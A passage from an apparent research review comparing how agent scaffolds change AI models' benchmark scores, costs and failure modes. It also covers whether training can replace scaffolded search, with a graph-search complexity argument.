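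How much the scaffold matters also depends on how success is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average score in the study, and its score varies little between scaffolds (a standard deviation of 1.93 points). But the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varies by 9.1 points, and for both GLM models that share varies by 13.5. Choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, instead of using one scaffold for all models, raised full-credit completion on other tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost unchanged. The scaffold therefore matters more to a company that needs tasks fully completed than to one that needs a high average score. With only one run per combination, though, some of the variation is noise.

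*LongHarness Bench* (2026) also found larger gains for weaker models, in tasks that require reasoning over long texts. It compares each scaffold with the model answering directly. With the best scaffold for each model, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5%, GLM-5.3 from 9.5% to 42.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60% to 68%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which started at almost the same score as GLM-5.3, rose only from 10% to 25%. Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the scores also biases these gains upward. Some scaffolds lowered scores greatly. For example, OpenCode lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one kind of search task from 44% to zero.

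The choice of scaffolds can also affect whether sensitivity to the scaffold appears to change with a model's ability. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, gave each model either a shared scaffold or its native one to work in. The shared scaffold did better in 11 of 20 pairings of model and task, and the native one in 9. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, results from the shared scaffolds alone suggested that sensitivity changes with ability, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers included the native scaffolds.

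### Pass rates and tokens

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found small differences in pass rate between scaffolds but very large differences in token use. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands software kit on 50 command-line tasks. They gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and a limit of 15 minutes per task.

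| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates for one model differ by at most 8 points, but 50 tasks are too few to show that the true gaps are small. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The scaffolds also shared a system prompt, which removed one of the ways they normally differ.

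With both models, scaffolds with equal pass rates failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped when it got stuck, OpenCode more often ran out of time, and OpenHands more often submitted a wrong answer or reached its limit of 40 turns. On eight tasks that involved writing something from scratch, OpenHands passed 69% of its 16 attempts, while each of the others passed 38% of theirs. This is a small sample, so it only hints that scaffolds with equal overall pass rates have different strengths.

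The 40-fold difference in tokens between Goose and OpenCode is probably much too large. Goose's figure with Qwen comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or about 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's very short preamble alone, so Goose's counter probably omits most of the text the scaffold resends each turn. Vats and Golev maintain that the ratio holds because Goose reports totals, but they also list differences in token accounting among the ratio's likely causes. On the tasks in *Harness-Bench*, which counts all input and output tokens, OpenCode used 331,000 tokens per task, 1.3 times Goose's 249,000.

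*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports more reliable costs, since it prices each run's own tokens at the vendor's list prices. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate. A light scaffold isn't always cheap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because the history grows with each step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

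Dan and colleagues likewise found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. So the scaffold can have a large effect on token use even when it hardly affects the score, but the size of that effect depends on the model.

### Comparing the model's effect with the scaffold's

Several wider studies conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold. In Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the architectures to the tasks. Rodionov (2026) reports in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* that, among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the architecture did. The architecture still made a difference for a given model.

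According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Sun and colleagues' *Agents' Last Exam* found that scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Most of those figures come from single runs. The 5.2-fold ratio in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* compares eight models with four scaffolds. The scaffolds' average effects range from 4.2 points below Claude Code to 4.5 points above it, if scores run from 0 to 1.

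Both comparisons cover more models than scaffolds, which slightly widens the range of results across models, and including one weak model can widen it much further. These results are useful to a company choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but they are little evidence of whether the scaffold matters to a company that has already picked its model.

A small difference between scaffolds can also hide a large contribution from what they share. In Rodionov's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3, a better model or more reasoning effort often raised the score by more than switching between his scaffold variants did. But he points out that every variant kept the same game-specific organisation and control, so the comparison couldn't measure how much those contributed.

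### How much of this is a trend

Most of these results don't show how the gains from scaffolding change over time. METR, Dan and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Vats and Golev all tested models from a single period, and none of them ran an older and a newer model from the same family in the same minimal and elaborate scaffolds. The weaker models in *Harness-Bench* are a poor substitute for older ones, because the developer of a small 2026 model such as Qwen3.8-27B could train it for agent work in ways that were not available for a 2024 model with a similar score.

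Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend, testing two families of five models each on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed fairly smoothly in the Qwen family. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode added little for DeepSeek-R1, more for V3 and V3.1, and almost nothing for V4-Pro. They suggest that a model needs some ability before it can use a complex scaffold, and later becomes good enough to manage without one. They ordered the models by a coding index and ran all of them with extended reasoning switched off, though people normally use the newest ones with it on.

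One pair of DeepSeek models in *What Does a Harness Buy?* moved in the opposite direction. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. Its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 21 and 20 in two runs of mini-SWE-agent and 27 in both runs of OpenCode. OpenCode, the more elaborate scaffold, went from three tasks behind to six or seven ahead. The older model was run only once in each scaffold, and on the larger task set the newer model's scores in the two scaffolds differed by under 2 points. This is therefore weak evidence that the gain grew, but it shows that a newer model does not always gain less.

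METR's earlier, informal tests also don't fit well with a decline in scaffolding gains, because native scaffolds had no large advantage on its tasks to begin with. METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and then with Opus 4, and later tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds in any of these tests. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from scaffolds more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent. The tasks differ, and many teams built their scaffolds specifically for SWE-bench. Either or both could explain the discrepancy.

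Another way to look for a trend is to keep the model fixed and change the age of the scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks with a Claude Code release from a year earlier. It did equally well with either the file-editing tools or the shell removed. The paper also cites Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran one model in 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled. A year of work on the scaffold seems to have added little that a strong model could use on the 45 tasks, though a test of that size could easily miss a gain of several points.

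## Measurements in which one model still varies widely

Other experiments from 2026 show that changing only the scaffold can nearly double a strong model's score. In the widest comparison, published in October, Li and colleagues scored 66 configurations. They ran five current models in four scaffolds that accept any developer's model: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness, and a coding agent they built from openJiuwen. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They tested each pairing on 120 general command-line tasks from TUA-Bench, 99 professional workflows from ALE-CLI, and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

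### Two models that trade places

On 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved the most in OpenHands and the fewest in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved the most in Pi and the fewest in OpenHands.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | Cost per task | GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% (36) | $12.93 | 49.2% (31) | $5.40 |
| Native (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% (31) | $12.38 | 55.6% (35) | $4.61 |
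| openJiuwen | 41.3% (26) | $19.19 | 54.0% (34) | $11.07 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% (22) | $17.82 | 52.4% (33) | $19.94 |
| Pi | 30.2% (19) | $20.28 | 60.3% (38) | $4.66 |

As the earlier noise estimate suggested, chance could easily produce GPT-6 Astra's 11-point spread but is unlikely to have produced Claude Opus 5's 27-point spread. If all five scaffolds suited a model equally well, its best and worst scores would differ by more than 24 points only about one time in twenty.

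The scores only partly establish that the ranking reverses. In Pi, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 30 points, more than three standard errors. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 leads by 8 points, or five tasks, which is less than one standard error, so it is unclear which model is better there. The scores do show that the difference between the models depends on the scaffold, since it changes by 38 points from OpenHands to Pi, about three times the standard error of such a change.

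Kimi K3 solved 18 tasks in openJiuwen, 11 in DeepSeek Harness and 7 in each of the other two scaffolds, a spread that chance could only just produce. Two other results suggest that the effect is real. Kimi K3 solved eight tasks in openJiuwen that it failed in DeepSeek Harness, and only one in DeepSeek Harness that it failed in openJiuwen. It also scored highest in openJiuwen on the other two benchmarks, by 5.6 and 6.9 points.

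For the other four models, the best scaffold changes from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues conclude that the right scaffold depends on the task, but noise could produce much of this pattern. GLM-5.3's best scaffold leads by one task on Terminal-Bench 4, and its best on TUA-Bench leads by 0.15 points. If a model's four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come first on all three benchmarks only one time in sixteen.

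### Native scaffolds and cost

The developer's own scaffold was not reliably the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex trailed the best alternative on every benchmark, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. All six gaps are smaller than their standard errors. The comparison is slightly unfair to the native scaffolds, because each is compared with whichever of four others scored highest. These results are therefore compatible with METR's finding of no clear difference between native scaffolds and its own.

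The differences in cost are much larger. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra made 11,879 model calls in DeepSeek Harness and 2,560 in Pi. It cost over four times as much in DeepSeek Harness and solved five fewer tasks, so the total cost per solved task was $38.08 in DeepSeek Harness and $7.72 in Pi. With Claude Opus 5, Pi was the worst and most expensive of the five scaffolds, at $67.24 per solved task, and OpenHands was the cheapest, at $22.63.

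### Hung commands and malformed calls

To find the causes, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. Most of the decisive differences came from what the scaffold did after something failed.

In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 had to use GIMP, an image editor, to move a text box in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it wrote a command that left GIMP waiting for input forever. Pi has no default time limit on commands, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and produced no file. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model. Kimi K3 then worked out that its script lacked a command to quit GIMP, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it pixel by pixel and finished. The whole run took 11 minutes. Across TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, 34 runs in Pi ended in a command that never returned.

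Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model reaches its output limit mid-turn. Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Errors in the provider's data stream also lowered Pi's results, cutting off 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues counted these as system failures because a more resilient scaffold could have recovered.

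OpenHands, by contrast, cut 55 runs short for repetition, most of them with Kimi K3, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. In a task to repair a payments pipeline, Kimi K3 had finished its design when it sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56 to 67% of its shell commands in Pi, which probably explains why the lack of a default limit hurt it so little. A model with this habit has already learned in training to do one error-handling job that a scaffold would otherwise do. Kimi K3 set no limit in the GIMP task, so it still needed the scaffold to set one.

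These causes explain Kimi K3's results better than those of Claude Opus 5, which had the largest gap. The 34 hung runs come from five models and two benchmarks, or about seven per model if evenly spread, but Claude Opus 5 solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4 alone. Li and colleagues don't trace that gap to a particular part of either scaffold.

The four general scaffolds differ mainly in access and error handling, because none prescribes much strategy. Pi has four tools and DeepSeek Harness has 26. Li and colleagues turned off planning and subagents in openJiuwen. OpenHands does include a task tracker and a tool for thinking, so support for planning could explain some of Claude Opus 5's advantage there. The study is good evidence that the choice of scaffold still matters, but it provides little evidence about whether prescribed planning or review still helps.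 Some of the spread could also disappear without further training, since a small software change can add a default time limit or resume an interrupted turn.

### Office work in ten languages

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix documents in several languages. A script checks each finished file and gives partial credit, so scores run from 0 to 1. Hermes, the most minimal scaffold, offers only a shell and leaves all planning to the model. These are the results for four of the models.

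| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has a spread of 22.5 points on a 100-point scale, while GLM-5.1's scores are within one point of each other. The paper calls these figures Pass@1, but each is the highest average score among up to three complete runs, so they are somewhat higher than ordinary accuracy. When the researchers instead took the best of the three results on each task, Claude Opus 4.8's spread fell to 14.1 points, so part of its low score in Codex comes from inconsistent work on tasks it can sometimes do well.

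Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 22.5 points. Even if every task were scored all or nothing, which would make the scores as noisy as possible, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. The small gaps mean little, however, because the scores for some pairings differ by one or two points between the paper's tables.

The table also gives a rough test of whether scaffolding gains shrink, using Hermes as the minimal scaffold. Claude Code's lead over Hermes grew from −0.3 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 11.8 points with Claude Opus 4.8, and from −0.5 to 3.2 with GLM models. Both changes are contrary to the prediction, although the standard error for the change with the Claude models could be as high as 9 points. The cause is also unclear, because Claude Code has both an internal planner and different tools from Hermes, and Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 4.8 more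 heavily in Claude Code. Bai and colleagues' experiments showed that training in one scaffold can make a model weaker in others. Li, Liu and colleagues did not investigate why either Claude model did so badly in Codex, although GLM-5.2 had its best score with the same tools.

### Specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues studied older and more varied evidence from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of its models twice on a benchmark, once in a general scaffold and once in a scaffold made for that benchmark. In the general scaffold, the model takes every action, including searching the web, by writing Python code. Their data cover 18 models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

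Most of the specialist scaffolds improved average accuracy, but the benefit varied a lot. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, a self-debugging scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a specialist research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The ranking of models stayed largely the same across scaffolds on SciCode, another scientific coding benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

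The researchers also compared how well the choice of model and the choice of scaffold explain differences in performance. A regression that used only the benchmark and the price of the run explained 52% of the variance, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the scaffold to this regression improved the fit more than adding the model did.

This comparison probably understates the model's effect, because stronger models often cost more and the regression already accounted for price. It also covers few general scaffolds, and the specialist ones may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance.

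Because the specialist scaffolds were built for particular tasks, these results come closer than Li and colleagues' results to testing the claim about elaborate scaffolds. But Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the specialist scaffolds are designed to be quite general, and their data can't separate the effects of tools, prompts, memory and repeated attempts. So although a specialist scaffold often beats this particular general one, the data don't establish that its strategy is the reason.

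### One model falls by half on CORE-Bench

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must run the code and report particular results. They corrected errors in the original, removed tasks with shortcuts, and tested several models on the resulting 39 tasks.

| Model | Native scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
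|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent is a scaffold made for this benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex and only 20 in CORE-Agent, despite having more time in CORE-Agent, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent. Its three extra successes over Claude Code are within the range of chance, and CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task instead of 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of those Claude Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct answer. The models' reasoning settings also varied between scaffolds, and GPT-5.4's OpenCode score comes from a higher setting than its other two scores.

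The scaffold changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading the image was safe when the paper's code had run properly, but models that turned to it after giving up on the code were right only about half the time. CORE-Agent runs were also more likely to rewrite the paper's code from scratch, which succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for a targeted repair. Codex runs used targeted repairs 82% of the time and CORE-Agent runs 49%.

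In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data files pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault in the same scaffold, but it deleted the links, made new ones and solved the task. Both faults blocked access to files, but their effect on the result depended on the model.

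GPT-5.4's drop in CORE-Agent therefore came from both access problems and worse strategies. It fits one part of the argument against elaborate scaffolds, that a scaffold can lower the score of a model that works well without it. The study also included a small test of delegation, a common feature of elaborate scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex's default setup and between 92.3% and 97.4% when Nadgir and colleagues varied the number of subagents that could run at once. These scores differ by at most two tasks, but they were too close to 100% for delegation to add much.

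Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best scaffold for each task afterwards would have raised both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%. Some of that gain would probably come from having three attempts at each task.

Even a version change within one scaffold can have a large effect. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in an earlier release of Codex than in a later one. In the later release, the model issued about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many output tokens. Anyone who compares an old model with a new one in "Codex" therefore needs to check that both used the same release.

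### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The gap that attracted the most attention came in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for the model in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The score measures how much of each game the model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The games came from the benchmark's semi-private set, which is not published for developers to practise on.

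ARC Prize calls the first scaffold the Standard harness. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses, and works the same way for every developer's models. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
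|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort level, the gap between the two scaffolds ranges from 36 to 81 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. On the combinations of game and effort level that GPT-6 Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

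OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem two months earlier. It explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later measurements with GPT-6 Astra show the same effect.

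Neither scaffold includes instructions for exploring a game or planning moves, so the gap comes from whether the model can access its earlier reasoning. This is consistent with the claim that prescribed strategy is losing its value, but it also shows that training can make part of a scaffold more important. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a scaffold that discards it removes something the models have learned to use.

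ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same minimal interface. A score with the adapter also depends on the quality of OpenAI's context software, and another developer's adapter would work differently. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which provide all the information needed. It now reports both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each scaffold keeps between actions.

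Comparing scores across the two scaffolds can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore 55 points when both models use the Standard scaffold, compared with 92 points in those reports.

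### One instruction and a scripted reset

One difference in Rodionov's October 2026 experiments on ARC-AGI-3 does seem to depend partly on strategy. He built a general agent on Codex, with a shell, Python and a folder for its files, and used it unchanged on several kinds of task. A small control program prompts the model to continue whenever it stops before the task is over.

In the first version, the instruction was to keep working until the task was complete. In the second, Rodionov changed only that instruction, telling the model to work as long as it was confident and to stop and report any problem or doubt. The control program responds to the report by reminding the model of its goal, suggesting it reread the task description if needed, and telling it to continue. It gives no other advice.

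He then added one rule specific to ARC-AGI-3, under which the control program, instead of the model, restarts a level after the model loses. Finally, he compared these agents with a specialised one from his earlier work, which also organises the game record by level and attempt, follows a structured sequence of prompts, and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works. These are average scores on the 25 public games.

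| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Changed instruction | Instruction and scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The changed instruction raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Scripted restarts then closed 34 to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent, even though the general agent's task description already explained when to restart. Each figure is an average of only two or three repetitions, but the four agents rank in the same order in every row.

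The changed instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinth games that Rodionov had not used to develop the instruction. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the effects were small, ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. An instruction that helps a model explore an unfamiliar game may do little for ordinary command-line work.

The two rows at extra-high effort amount to the two-by-two test that Zhang and colleagues call for. The specialised agent's lead over the general one did not shrink: it was 20.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 21.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead equalled 42% of the points the general agent missed with GPT-5.5 and 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol to maximum effort cut the lead to 8.3 points, but the general agent was then close to a full score, and the lead still equalled 79% of the points it missed.

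This contradicts the claim that elaborate scaffolds lose their advantage, at least for these two models on these games. The restart rule is closer to error handling because it handles failed attempts, but requiring a written account of the game and organising the work in a fixed way are strategy. The evidence is limited because Rodionov developed the specialised agent on ARC-AGI-3, the models are only one step apart, and he did not test the agent's strategic parts separately.

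The better agents also used more computation. At extra-high effort, the specialised agent used about four times as many cost-weighted tokens as the general one with GPT-5.5, and about 1.7 times as many with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov thinks the scaffolds may help by making the model think longer at difficult points, but his experiments can't separate this effect from that of better procedures. Giving the general agent the same token budget as the specialised one, to spend on extra attempts or longer reasoning, would help separate the two.

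Access to tools still seems to matter more than strategy on these games. On the same public set, with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Rodionov's general agent scored 89.6%, while OpenAI's version without tools scored 38.3% even with the model's reasoning retained. The 51-point difference does not cleanly measure the effect of a shell, Python and files, because the two set-ups differ in other ways, such as images of the game screen and a limit on actions per level in Rodionov's. But it is about six times as large as the 8.3 points that his specialised agent added at the same effort level.

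## What a scaffold can add that training may not replace

Rodionov's specialised agent kept its lead from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a lead may last because training has not caught up yet, or because some of what a scaffold computes cannot fit into the weights of the same model, however long a developer trains it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) looks for such a limit in principle, first with experiments and then with a proof.

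Researchers build a teacher by putting a model inside a search procedure that calls it many times and records what has been tried. They write out the teacher's runs as text and train a student on them, usually a model of the same size as the one inside the teacher. If the student then matches the teacher without the search procedure, training has replaced the scaffold.

### Students that stay below their teachers

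The first experiments use transformers with two layers and about 680,000 parameters. One task is to write a string of 64 correctly matched brackets of four types. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. Each task has a familiar test set, which resembles the training data, and an unfamiliar one, which has different proportions of bracket types or longer puzzle solutions.

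One scaffold backtracks. After each step the model proposes, it estimates *V*, the chance that the model will finish correctly from that point, and compares it with the chance before the step:

probability of undoing the step = max[*ε*, 1 − *V*(after)/*V*(before)]

*ε* is a small minimum. If a move cuts the chance of finishing from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold undoes it with probability 0.75. The other scaffold runs A\* search on Sokoban. It keeps a queue of board positions and always expands the one with the lowest total of moves made plus distance the box has left to travel. The model narrows the options to its two most likely moves. The A\* teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

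Students fine-tuned from the original model stayed near that model's accuracy and well below the teacher's. Students trained from scratch on the traces did worse than the original model. Gai and colleagues varied the number of recorded runs from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the share of ordinary solutions mixed in, the source of the puzzles and the format of the traces, but no combination closed the gap with the teacher.

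The backtracking comparison puts the student at some disadvantage. In one version, the scaffold estimates *V* by sampling completions from the model. It used one sample when producing the training runs but 1,000 when the researchers measured the teacher, so the student learned from a much noisier search than the one it was compared with. This can't explain the A\* result, because that scaffold does not use *V*.

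The gap shrank when the student had more capacity relative to the task. Larger students eventually overtook the backtracking teachers. With A\*, the gap fell from 65 points to 13 as the student grew, but no student matched the teacher.

A simpler scaffold also helped, though less than it first appears. Whenever a checker flagged a mistake in a bracket string, the scaffold deleted the last four brackets and let the model rewrite them. The student learned to write its own backtracking marker, but software outside the model still had to carry out each deletion. On familiar strings, the student's best score was 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for the model alone and 99.6% for the teacher with a perfect checker, so there was little gain to absorb. On unfamiliar strings, where the scaffold helped most, the same student scored 67.7%, compared with 65.0% for the model alone and 87.3% for the teacher.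 Without the deletions, the student scored 47.0%.

The third change was a longer chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained models to write out only the first few steps of a 20-operation calculation in arithmetic modulo 11. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept one that an error-free checker accepted. Without the scaffold, accuracy jumped when the written chain went from 18 steps to 19, nearly the whole calculation, and matched the scaffold's from there.

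Gai and colleagues then tried competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solves about 31% of the problems in one attempt. The scaffold organises calls to the model as a tree, in which the bottom calls solve the problem independently and each higher call reads several solutions and writes a new one. With four branches at each of three levels, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls and reaches 43.6%. Student models trained to write out a whole tree in one go recovered most of the gain when the trees were small, but levelled off near 36% as the trees grew. Training more of the model's weights added at most a couple of percentage points, while a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

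The gap of about 7.6 points on 500 test problems is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but its cause is less certain. A model with 4 billion parameters is usually better at mathematics to begin with, so its success doesn't show that it absorbed the tree. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, which would have let the student reason at length, and trained only on recorded runs, without reinforcement learning.

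A more practical obstacle is that a scaffold's full transcript can be too long for a model to learn to reproduce in one pass. The strongest model in the study, QED-Nano, has 4 billion parameters, and its developers trained it specifically to write Olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls gave it no clear gain over a single attempt. A tree of 40 calls did produce a clear gain, but the complete transcript of one such run is about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window.

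### Why a search can be harder than its steps

A search can combine many easy steps into a calculation much harder than any one of them. The standard example is finding a route through a graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way links. In a graph with five nodes and the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2 and 4→5, the task might be to determine whether there is a route from node 1 to node 5.

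Breadth-first search explores outwards from the start, one link at a time. The scaffold keeps a visited set of every node it has reached and a frontier of the nodes it reached in the latest round. In each round, it checks for links from the frontier to unvisited nodes.

| Round | Frontier | Links checked | New nodes found | Visited set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 1→5 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
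| 2 | 2, 3 | 2→4, 2→5, 3→4, 3→5 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4→5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

No unvisited nodes remain, so the frontier is empty after the next round, the search stops, and the answer is yes. The scaffold made nine checks. For each one, the model only had to look up one entry in the table of links, without remembering any earlier check. The scaffold stored three lists of five yes-or-no marks each, for the visited set, the current frontier and the next frontier.

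If the last link ran from 5 to 4 instead, the first eight checks would give the same results, but the ninth would fail, the frontier would be empty and the answer would be no. Without the scaffold, a model that has to answer immediately must combine all this information inside its network. A network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of processing stages, but the longest route grows with the graph.

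Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct networks in which each additional layer roughly doubles the distance the model can look ahead. With *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, the model can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links, or 129 links for ten layers. But for any fixed number of layers, some graphs have routes longer than the model can look ahead.

The formal version uses three classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

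- AC⁰ contains problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth.
- NL contains yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve by guessing steps while keeping only a few counters in memory. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, because simple circuits can translate every other NL problem into it.

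Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, but nobody has proved it. Assuming it is true, Gai and colleagues prove two things about a graph with *N* nodes:

1. An AC⁰ circuit can check a single link. A breadth-first-search scaffold that can make such checks decides whether a route exists with at most *N*² of them and a memory proportional to *N*.
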